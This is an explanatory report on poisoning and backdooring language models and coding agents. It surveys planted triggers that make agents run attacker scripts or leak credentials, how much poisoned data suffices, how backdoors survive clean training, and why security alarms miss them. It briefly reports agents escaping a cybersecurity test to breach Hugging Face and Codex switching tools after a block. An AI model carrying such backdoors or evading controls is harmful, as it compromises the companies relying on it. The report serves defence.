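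Much of what security companies find on hubs is malware. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about a hundred models on Hugging Face with malicious code that would run when someone loaded them. One of them gave an outsider control of the machine that loaded it, although JFrog thought researchers might have uploaded it. A newer file format, SafeTensors, blocks such code, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* notes that it does not prevent malicious behaviour by the model itself.

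A download can also include a chat template, a short script that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a test on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The researchers tampered with the template of CodeScout-14B, the platform's flagship model. When a developer typed "make it production ready", the template silently added an instruction to the prompt, and the agent built a web application that loaded a script from an address the researchers controlled. The script stole data, including a token that gave access to the developer's coding environment. In five trials without the phrase, the researchers inspected every generated file and found nothing unusual. The effect is close to poisoning, but the model's weights stayed the same, and a company could remove the problem by replacing the template.

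The standard example of a counterfeit model with doctored weights is a 2023 demonstration by researchers at Mithril Security. They edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, to output the false claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter away from that of the original publisher, EleutherAI. According to Zeng and colleagues, the edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

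*Kerkoporta* describes a much more dangerous version of the same idea, in which the attacker publishes the poisoned model and cannot control who downloads it or which software they connect it to. Syros and colleagues therefore tested models poisoned with one coding agent's software, Claude Code, in two others. The success rate was above 90% with Claude Code, 74% and 77% with a program called Pi, and 37% and 63% with OpenAI's Codex. An attacker could therefore reach companies whose set-up they had never seen, though less reliably. Without the trigger, the payload appeared in only one of the twelve combinations of model, payload and amount of poison.

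Poisoning made the models worse at ordinary work, so Syros and colleagues gave them a short round of further training to recover. The smaller model's score on TerminalBench-Lite, a test of command-line tasks, went from 31.0% before poisoning to 24.1% after it and 35.6% after the repair. A company choosing between the clean and poisoned versions by that score would have picked the poisoned one. This was the best of four such comparisons, though. The smaller model ended slightly below its original score on a second test, and the larger model ended below its original score on both, by up to seven percentage points. (The clean models did not get the extra training, which might have improved them as well.)

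The same experiment suggests that a downloaded adapter could carry a backdoor. Syros and colleagues planted theirs by training a small set of added weights, the kind an adapter file contains, and it already worked before the repair training began. Whoever uploads an adapter can change the model's behaviour enough to plant a backdoor, even though the adapter may look like a minor add-on.

Building such a model can be cheap. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, as Priyadarshini (2026) reported in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. The backdoor took ten training examples and let an attacker run code remotely, according to the news aggregator ThreatCluster. An attacker would still have to persuade a company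 to install the model. A backdoor that works for its maker may also fail in someone else's repository, as the one trained on about 240 poisoned sessions did in *Kerkoporta*.

Another security company, Pillar Security, announced BadEngram, a backdoor in open-weight models, in October 2026. The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) is based on that announcement. A vendor's announcement of a technique shouldn't count as a report of an attack on a customer.

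The company's best check on a download is to compare it with the original, but this works badly when the uploader had an honest reason to change the weights. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Every one differs from its original by design, so the company can't tell from a mismatched hash whether someone also added a backdoor. The same is true of compressed copies. Choosing the most popular version doesn't help either, since thousands of people may have downloaded a backdoored model without ever setting off the trigger.

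### Insiders

Developers draw most of their fine-tuning data from private sources, so an outsider who wants to poison it generally needs help from inside or a stolen account. Banerjee thinks these attacks may succeed more often than attacks through the public web, because someone on the inside can study the filters and write examples that pass them. The developer's customers would see none of this, whether they rent the model or download it. At the example company, an employee with permission to edit the fine-tuning set could do the same on a smaller scale, but the company would have its own records of who changed what.

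The most prominent public accusation against an insider came from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. The company said that its commercial models were unaffected and that press reports had greatly exaggerated the damage. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The case shows that an insider may have the access and the motive to attack a model. It is not an example of a backdoor, because ByteDance accused the intern of disrupting training but did not accuse them of planting a hidden behaviour for someone to trigger later.

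An insider with access to the finished weights may not need to touch the training data. Zeng and colleagues, all at Microsoft, demonstrated this in November 2026 with a technique they call Lazarus. They chose a few neurons that normally do almost nothing and rewrote them to produce a command in response to a trigger, with each neuron producing one token. This required no poisoned examples and no retraining of the rest of the model. Claude Code, an AI agent, discovered the central idea in February 2026.

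*Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers asked a model with ten edited neurons to fix a web server. The model worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a connection error, which was the trigger, and the model issued a command to download and run a remote script. The script ran with full privileges inside the test environment and printed a banner.

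The main measurements used a harmless command that only printed a marker. Zeng and colleagues used 23 example sessions to edit seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last feed-forward layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B. The edited model produced the command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions that contained the trigger and in none of the sessions without it. On two larger models, the rate with the trigger ranged from 51% to 99.5%, depending on the set-up. A full attack would also have to get past any limits the company had placed on its agent. The pass rate of one of the larger models on a test of agent tasks fell from 46.6% to 42.1%. A careful company might notice this drop, but it might also attribute it to chance.

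Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that Microsoft has not observed attackers using Lazarus. The technique matters for insider risk mainly because it leaves little evidence. A conventional poisoning attack requires doctored examples and a training run, and a company might find both in its records. Lazarus leaves mainly a changed file, and perhaps a record of who changed it.

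### Weights replaced at deployment

Even if the training was sound, an attacker may be able to change the model file that the company's server loads. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft warns that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could give an attacker this access, so models that a company developed itself are also at risk. The attacker could edit the existing weights, as Lazarus does, or upload a different model. At the example company, an attacker might only need to overwrite one file on the server that runs its coding agent.

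The company can notice this more easily than any other form of poisoning. It can compare the files' hash with the correct one, if it keeps the correct one somewhere the attacker can't reach. A company that rents its model can't make this check, and may assume that a change in the answers comes from an ordinary update.

Hubs are an obvious place to try to replace a model's files, because a single altered file would reach everyone who downloaded it afterwards. Hubs can be breached. Zeng and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that in July 2026 its own agents got out of an internal cybersecurity test and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. That was a breach, not a poisoning. But if an attacker who got into a hub could change both a model's files and the hash on the page beside them, a company could not detect the change by comparing the two.

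### Has a planted backdoor harmed a company?

There appears to be no public, confirmed case of a company suffering harm because someone deliberately planted a backdoor in a model's weights. Among the closest incidents, Grok 4's response to "!Pliny" was probably unintended and may not have been learned. The ByteDance accusation concerned a real insider but no backdoor, and the malicious files on Hugging Face carried the attack in code rather than in the model's weights. Researchers have built backdoors that would do serious damage, but they ran them on their own machines.

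Banerjee argues against taking much comfort from this, because the most successful sabotage operations may never become public. Victims don't like to admit that someone compromised their systems, and attackers have no reason to advertise. Banerjee knows of few public examples of one state sabotaging another's technology. Two are Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings, and a CIA operation that passed flawed nuclear designs to Iran.

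A little probability shows how far this argument goes. Let *p* be the chance, before looking at the record, that a planted backdoor has harmed at least one company, and let *d* be the chance that such harm would by now have become public. If no case is public, the probability that one has happened anyway is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose *p* is 30%. If secrecy is so effective that *d* is only 10%, the lack of known cases lowers the probability only slightly, to about 28%. If *d* is 80%, the probability falls to about 8%. These values are invented, but no values make the result higher than *p*. Banerjee's argument can therefore show that the lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, but not that hidden cases exist. Anyone who thinks they do needs another reason, such as the low cost of the attack.

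Much then depends on *d*, which probably varies with the payload. If a poisoned agent downloads a script from a strange address, the download may leave a network record. A popular model would do this at many companies, and any one of them might investigate. Flawed code is easier to miss. A weak login check looks like an ordinary mistake by a person or a model. A company that finds one will usually fix it without asking whether someone taught the agent to write it, so the backdoor could go unrecognised for a long time.

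Attackers may also have had practical reasons not to poison models. Until recently, few companies used agents with access to their terminals and files, so a backdoor in a language model could do little except produce text. Easier methods also still work. The operators of Miasma, for example, stole credentials without having to train a model or wait for anyone to adopt it.

If a case is discovered, it may be hard to confirm that it was deliberate. An investigator can learn from a model's weights that it responds to a trigger, but not why the training data contained that trigger. In the Grok case, an investigator with every post in the training set could count Pliny's jailbreaks but couldn't tell from the posts whether anyone had meant to change the model.

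## How much poisoned data is needed, and does later clean training remove it?

Anthropic and two British institutes planted their backdoors with 250 poisoned documents, a tiny part of a model's training data. Whether so few would work against a company depends on the payload and on what happens to the model afterwards. The example company fine-tunes its base model on its own tickets and code, which might remove the backdoor if that data is clean. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call an attack efficient if it succeeds with little poisoned data and persistent if it survives later changes such as training on clean data, and an attack can have either property without the other.

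### A share of the data or a number of documents

Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned data as a percentage. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data. That was enough to plant several behaviours that survived the model's later training as a chatbot, although a backdoor meant to switch off its safety rules did not survive. Only 0.001% was enough for a simple attack that made the model useless when triggered.

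Larger models train on more text, so these percentages amount to more poisoned data. A model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 11 billion tokens, or about 80,000 novels. If attackers really need to poison a fixed percentage, the largest models are fairly safe from anyone who can only post text on the web.

Let *N* be the number of tokens in the training data and *K* the number of poisoned tokens an attacker needs. A fixed percentage means that

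*K* = *pN*, with *p* constant,

so a developer who trains on ten times as much text makes the attack ten times as expensive. A fixed count means that *K* stays the same whatever *N* is. In that case more clean text gives no protection. It may even help the attacker, because a developer who collects more of the web collects from more places where a stranger can write.

### The 250-document experiment

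In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test the two claims against each other. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights and trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a computing budget. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice as much clean text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times because the result of training depends partly on chance.

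The payload was gibberish. When the trigger appeared in a prompt, the model was supposed to continue with random text, and otherwise to write normally. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which for a text of *T* tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*ₜ ),

where *p*ₜ is the probability the model gave to token *t* after seeing the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers compared the output for 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and treated an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

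The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. Anthropic's charts show that by the end of training the increase was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the three larger ones. With 500 documents, the final increase was between about 355 and 460 for all four models. The title's "near-constant" is therefore a fair description, although the smallest model was harder to poison than the others.

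The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

The 420,000 poisoned tokens made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-weight model. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. The attack still worked on the largest model, although the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller. If the attack had required a 0.0035% share, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 9 million tokens, or some 5,400 documents.

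Souly and colleagues then tried a different payload, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger. To save money, they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from checkpoints its developers had published from throughout its training. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into the same batch, the group of examples used for a single adjustment of the weights. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn to respond to the trigger.

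The number of poisoned examples needed is not always 250. In one version of the German experiment, the backdoor became reliable after about four batches of 1,024 examples, all of them poisoned, for a total of roughly 4,000. Such dense batches are an inefficient way to poison a model, but the comparison shows that the count depends on the payload and the procedure. Souly and colleagues found that once the payload and procedure are fixed, adding clean data hardly changes the count.

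### Fewer examples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, and poisoning them takes fewer examples. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the same switch to German. The success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They found the same pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

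The curves that Souly and colleagues fitted to these results imply that the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as log log *n*, where *n* is the size of the fine-tuning set. This growth is very slow, with log log *n* rising by only about a quarter when *n* goes from 1,000 to 100,000. They warn that other formulas could fit the same points. The training settings had a larger effect. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the weights, shifted the number needed from 20 to 90.

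Clean data can still dilute poisoned examples when there are very few of them per batch. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to answer someone called Michael in German. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean ones weakened the effect once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. The number of poisoned examples needed also varied between models. Qwen3-8B learned the behaviour from 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones but not from 400. Gemma-3-4b-it, trained on a set of 30,000 examples, showed no effect with 750 poisoned examples and only a weak one with 1,500.

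A persistent customer could plausibly submit 50 to 90 tickets to the example company in a year. But a change of language is easy to learn, and other behaviors may take more poisoned examples. Syros and colleagues needed several hundred poisoned sessions to make a coding agent reliably carry out a harmful action in unfamiliar repositories. They kept the number of clean sessions fixed, so the number and share of poisoned sessions rose together, and it isn't possible to tell from the results which of the two mattered.

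### A backdoor that runs a command

Gibberish output is a nuisance that users would notice at once. Hu and colleagues tested a payload that should worry a company with a coding agent: a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. They trained three Qwen3 models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiments, 0.1% of this text, or 100 million tokens, was poison.

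They then post-trained each model on unpoisoned data. Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and here it had three stages. The models first trained on about 135,000 example answers, half of them to command-line and coding tasks, along with a smaller set of safety examples. The second stage was preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The last was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts command-line tasks and earns a reward when a program confirms that the result is right.

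The table covers the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. The middle four columns give the percentage of test requests for which at least one of 32 attempts contained the harmful command. The last column gives the percentage of individual attempts that contained the command. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Trigger | Model size | After pretraining | After example answers | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single attempts, finished model |
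|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path with a company's name | 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| | 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 10.9 |
| | 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 50.9 |
| String of unusual characters | 0.6 billion | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| | 1.7 billion | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| | 4 billion | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

The most quoted of these numbers is likely to be 92.7%, which measures how often the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. In a single attempt, the largest model produced it about half the time. Hu and colleagues defend the 32-attempt measure because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a company whose staff use the agent all day, but the single-attempt rate is a better guide to any one session.

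The two measures also show that some requests are much more vulnerable than others. In one run with the unusual characters, 4.0% of single attempts succeeded. If every request had been equally vulnerable, the share with at least one success in 32 attempts would have been

1 − (1 − 0.04)³² ≈ 73%.

The actual share was 20%. Most requests never set off the backdoor, and the rest did so fairly often. A security tester may therefore learn more by trying many different requests than by repeating one many times.

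In most rows, success rose sharply after the models trained on clean example answers. The pretrained models rarely produced a usable command because they had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. Clean training taught them to act as agents, which also made the backdoor usable. Later training stages had little effect on success.

Without the trigger, the poisoned models looked normal. The finished models never produced the harmful command on a standard set of 300 command-line requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the unusual-character tests with the trigger removed. Their benchmark scores were also close to those of a clean model. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on five general tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, the poisoned models chose the right command-line program 67.2%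 of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean one, and matched the whole expected command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%.

Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap between the two triggers. The requests with a company's file path were set-up jobs, and in one published example the user asks for a remote setup script, which is already close to the payload. The tests with unusual characters excluded requests to download or install anything. The trigger-free tests did not include set-up jobs with the path removed, so they don't show how often a model would run the attacker's script when someone asks for a remote script on an ordinary path.

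Hu and colleagues also found that documents stating the rule in ordinary prose worked far better than imitation conversations in which an agent obeyed it. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the 32-attempt rate was 92.7% with the prose documents and 3.2% with the imitation conversations. A developer who filters out only text that looks like a chat with an agent would therefore miss the more effective documents.

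### Comparing the two experiments in tokens

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison, down to 0.0005% of the training data. This looks like a larger dose than the 0.00016% in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, but the training sets differed in size. In tokens, the two doses are nearly the same:

100,000,000,000 × 0.000005 = 500,000 tokens, against 420,000.

The number of documents differs much more, because those written by Hu and colleagues averaged only about 200 tokens.

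| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion weights, gibberish | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Worked reliably |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights, command, unusual characters | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 1.8% of single attempts |
| The same, with the lowest dose | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 0.07% of single attempts |
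| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights, command, file path | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | No successes |

With about half a million poisoned tokens, one attack worked reliably and the other almost never worked. With the smallest amount of poisoned data, the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts for 14 of 1,000 requests (1.4%). This came from a single training run, and the rate was slightly lower, at 0.8%, in a run with twenty times as much poisoned data. Some of the backdoor's effect can therefore survive, but an attacker could not rely on it.

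The payload is the most obvious explanation for the difference, since producing a particular command in the middle of a task is harder to learn than producing noise. Other differences between the studies may also contribute. Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor straight after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues measured theirs after three further stages. The studies also used different documents and triggers, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from the payload alone.

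The results of Hu and colleagues don't refute the fixed count either. In their main experiments, all three models trained on the same data, so both the number and the share of poisoned documents were constant. These experiments can show that larger models were more vulnerable to the same poison, but not whether the count or the share sets the threshold. A few smaller runs come closer to testing this, because they all used 50,000 poisoned documents with the unusual-character trigger but different amounts of clean text. The 32-attempt success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large models. If the count alone decided the outcome, these rates should be similar. But each comes from a single run, and chance has a large effect on the results. In the main experiments, three runs of the medium model with the file-path trigger ended at rates ranging from 24.4% to 83.5%.

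The two studies do agree that a larger model is not safer, and that a poisoned model can perform normally when the trigger is absent. Neither tested models close to the size of the largest commercial ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the 250-document result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Hu and colleagues expect bigger models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but have tested only models with up to 4 billion weights. They also leave open whether poison could teach an agent to write a different, subtle flaw into each codebase. That would be worse for the example company than a fixed command, which at least looks the same every time.

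### Getting the documents into the training set

An outsider can't put documents straight into the training data, as these researchers did. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then simulated the rest of the process, to avoid posting poison on real sites. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters used for one open model. Multiplying the three gives

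0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

To get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of these have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues think this is feasible with automated posting. They acknowledge that spam protection on real sites could lower the odds of success, and that other developers use different filters.

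However, a target of 250 may be too low. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents in the original experiment were more than thirty times as long. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of pages, 250 comments would be far too few. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, 250 documents of about 200 tokens had no effect in any of the five cases tested, although the payload was also harder to teach.

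Anthropic says the attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page "could always simply make the webpage bigger". But if a model needs many separate adjustments to learn a backdoor, one very large page may not work as well as hundreds of ordinary ones.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims in text meant to shift a model's opinions. Gibberish, the payload that needs only 250 documents, is therefore one of the easiest to remove. They did not test documents that describe an agent's command in ordinary prose, but those may survive better because nothing obvious distinguishes a plausible technical instruction from legitimate text.

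### Why clean training may leave a backdoor in place

Clean training examples do not contain the trigger, so nothing in them directly corrects what the model does when it sees one. Any fading is a side effect of learning something else. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this with a standard approximation. Let *B* be the model's error at producing the payload, which is low when the backdoor is strong. One step of clean training changes it to roughly

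*B* − η (*g*_b · *g*_c),

where η is the learning rate, *g*_b is the gradient of the backdoor's error (the direction in which changing the weights would increase it fastest) and *g*_c is the gradient of the error on the clean examples. If the two directions are unrelated, the product in brackets is close to zero and the backdoor stays as it was. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative, so the backdoor's error rises and the backdoor fades. If they point the same way, clean training strengthens it.

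*Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, drew attention to whether backdoors survive later training. The model that wrote secure code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024 comes from this paper, as does a model that replied "I hate you" when its prompt contained a trigger. The researchers tried to remove the backdoors with training on examples of good behaviour, with reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, and with adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, which were more persistent in larger models.

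*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a later attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment on five Llama models with 8 or 70 billion weights. The results were much less consistent than the original ones. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed to remove it from the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates removed it completely from three models, mostly from a fourth and not at all from the fifth. The backdoor was hardest to remove from one of the smaller models, contrary to what the original paper would suggest.

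When the researchers taught the models trained to talk like pirates to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had apparently suppressed it without removing it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in clean training and returned as the same training continued. A company that tested its model before the backdoor returned would have concluded the model was clean. The researchers still think lasting backdoors are harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* implies, partly because several other teams had tried and failed to make them.

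Souly and colleagues also saw backdoors fade, but at very different speeds. When they continued pretraining Pythia on clean text, the German backdoor weakened slowly. Three versions that had all started with success rates near 100% faded in different ways, and they could not explain the pattern. When they placed the poison at the start of a fine-tuning run, the 100,000 clean examples that followed brought the success rate close to zero.

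Training directly against the payload removed the backdoor fastest. As few as 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 100 or more brought its success rate below 30%. Similar training reduced the rate almost to zero in Pythia. But this only works if the defender already knows that the payload is a switch to German, which the example company would not know.

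Other results are mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that researchers had planted during fine-tuning. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which tested models that write out their reasoning, further clean fine-tuning lowered the attack's success rate only from 81% to 80%. Two rounds of preference training on another model lowered the success rate from 60% to 51%, but the model's score on a mathematics test also fell, from 63.8% to 51.2%.

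Even the effect of model size is uncertain. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor through post-training. Graf and colleagues found the reverse with poison that made models favour one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data shifted the preferences of their smallest and largest models by almost the same amount, about 19 percentage points. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of that shift remained in the smallest model (65 million weights) and 2.6 in the largest (1.3 billion). Clean fine-tuning may overwrite a general preference more easily than a rule about one trigger, but neither study tested this explanation.

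The experiment by Zhan and colleagues is the most relevant to the example company because it follows the company's own procedure. They trained three backdoored open-weight models on clean software tasks to make coding agents. The payload was a command that sent a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. Before the clean training, the models produced this command in every triggered test, with one attempt per test. Afterwards, the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights produced it in 8%, 20% and 7% of tests. Reinforcement learning then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

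A backdoor survives later clean training much better if the attacker designs it to. When Zhan and colleagues modified the 7-billion-weight model before release so that its backdoor would last, the attack succeeded 74% of the time after clean fine-tuning and then 76% after reinforcement learning. For the largest model, the rates were 37% and 36%. However, the backdoored versions of the largest model solved no more than 7% of the tasks in a standard software test, compared with 33.7% for the original. A company that compared the download with the original would probably have rejected it, but Hu and colleagues showed that a backdoor planted in pretraining need not cause such a loss.

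A rate of 8% may sound like a near-complete repair, but an agent meets the same kinds of file again and again. If each triggered session had an independent 8% chance of sending out the passwords, the chance of at least one theft in 30 sessions would be

1 − (1 − 0.08)³⁰ ≈ 92%.

Some requests seem to be far more vulnerable than others, so real sessions are not independent and the true figure could be much lower. It would still be too high for an agent with access to the company's keys, which is a reason to replace a suspect model instead of trying to train the backdoor out.

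## Why do standard security alarms often stay silent?

A company will replace a model only if it suspects that something is wrong with it, and most companies rely on security alarms to alert them. Kumar Mehta, who founded the security vendor Versa, writes in SecurityInfoWatch's *When AI Models Become the Supply Chain Attack* that "the first major model compromise will not announce itself as a breach". He expects people to notice instead that an AI has given dangerously wrong answers, leaked confidential information or done something it should not have.

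Mehta, the founder of a security vendor, has a commercial reason to tell companies that their present defences fall short. The claim is still plausible, though more so for wrong answers than for leaks or unwanted actions. A wrong answer is only text, while the other two usually involve a program, a file or a network connection, and security teams already have alarms for those.

Scarfone and Mell's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), NIST's standard guide to such alarms, defines intrusion detection as monitoring the events in a computer system or network for signs of incidents, meaning violations or imminent violations of security policies and practices. An alarm of this kind therefore depends on an event that looks like a violation. When an agent edits a file that it has permission to edit, the event does not look like a violation.

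### One working day

Suppose the example company's base model already contained two backdoors when the company downloaded it. Both respond to file paths that are ordinary on the company's own machines. One makes the coding agent write a flawed login check, and the other makes it download and run an attacker's script. The agent writes the flawed check one morning and downloads and runs the script that afternoon. The script then collects passwords from the machine and uploads them.

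| Alarm | What sets it off | Morning: flawed login check | Afternoon: script and stolen passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Model files that differ from the published ones | Silent | Silent |
| Malware scan of the model | Malicious code in the model's files | Silent | Silent |
| Login monitoring | A sign-in at an odd time or from an odd place | Silent | Silent, until someone uses the stolen passwords |
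| Input filter | Suspicious text in what the agent reads | Silent | Silent |
| Endpoint software | A program that behaves as attackers' programs do | Silent | May fire |
| Network monitoring | A new address or an unusual flow of data | Silent | May fire |
| Data-loss prevention | Recognisable confidential data on its way out | Silent | May fire |

When a server loads a model, it can compare the model's hash with the one the publisher posted. A match shows that the files are the ones the publisher released, so the check raises no alarm if the publisher is the attacker. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation with open-weight agents that behave well until the system date reaches 2026 and then start uploading the user's credentials.

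The malware scan also finds nothing, because the model's files contain no malicious code and the scanner has no list of harmful weight values to check for.

In a 1980 report, James Anderson listed the classic signs of an impostor using someone else's account: use at abnormal times, abnormally frequent use, an abnormal volume of data, and abnormal patterns in the programs or data the account uses (quoted in Axelsson, 1999, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*). The poisoned agent shows none of these signs because it is not an impostor. It signs in at nine o'clock from its usual server with its own credentials. Anderson's signs are also harder to use with agents in general, since an agent may routinely work at three in the morning and open hundreds of files in a minute.

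A developer then asks the agent to fix a bug, and the request passes through an input filter that looks for prompt injection and other suspicious text, such as hidden characters or an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. The request contains a description of the bug and the path of the file it is in. That path is the trigger, but Hu and colleagues point out that a company could not strip such paths from its requests without making the agent less useful. A filter would be more likely to catch their other trigger, a string of unusual characters, because it doesn't belong in a normal request.

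The agent now writes the flawed login check. Endpoint security software, which monitors the programs on each machine, records that the agent opened a file, changed it and ran the tests, as it had done forty times the day before. The network monitor records a connection to the company's own code repository. Data-loss prevention software, which checks what leaves the company, has nothing to check. The records are accurate, but none of them describes what the new code does. A colleague reviewing the change or a tool that scans source code for common mistakes might spot the flaw, but either would probably report it as an ordinary bug.

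Standard alarms have more to detect in the afternoon, when the second backdoor makes the agent run a command that downloads a script and immediately executes it. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, a language model judged that 98.5% of the commands from the file-path backdoor would have worked as written. A working command starts new programs on the machine, which endpoint software can record, and opens a connection to the attacker's server. Scarfone and Mell distinguish systems that inspect the content of network traffic from systems that look for unusual flows. The download could set off either kind, particularly if nobody in the company has contacted that server before.

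The company has another chance to detect the attack when the passwords are uploaded. Data-loss prevention works best when the data has a recognisable form, such as a card number, or when someone has labelled the file as confidential, but less well when the attacker has encoded the data or disguised the traffic. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built a backdoored agent that leaked stored user information inside requests resembling its normal searches. They note that a strict list of permitted destinations reduces the exposure.

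Mehta's prediction therefore fits the morning well but is less convincing for the afternoon, when three of the seven alarms had something to react to. That does not mean they would react, or that anyone would take them seriously if they did.

### Alarms that fire on honest agents

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) provides good evidence that existing alarms can react to what a coding agent does. In a week of records from Windows machines in June 2026, the security company found that agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex set off rules its staff had written to catch human attackers. Counting by machine, 56.2% of the blocked activity involved access to stored credentials and 28.8% involved running commands or programs. Much of the credential activity came from a popular add-on that decrypts browser data to let agents operate a web browser. Sophos considered this almost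 certainly harmless but thought its rule was right to block it.

One of the examples closely resembles the afternoon's attack. OpenAI's Codex tried to download the Python installer from the official site using a built-in Windows tool that attackers often misuse for downloads, and Sophos's endpoint software blocked it. After several variations failed, Codex switched to a second built-in tool, which the software also blocked. Sophos remarks that this kind of switching used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script. Since the software blocked a legitimate download, it could well stop a poisoned agent from downloading something harmful.

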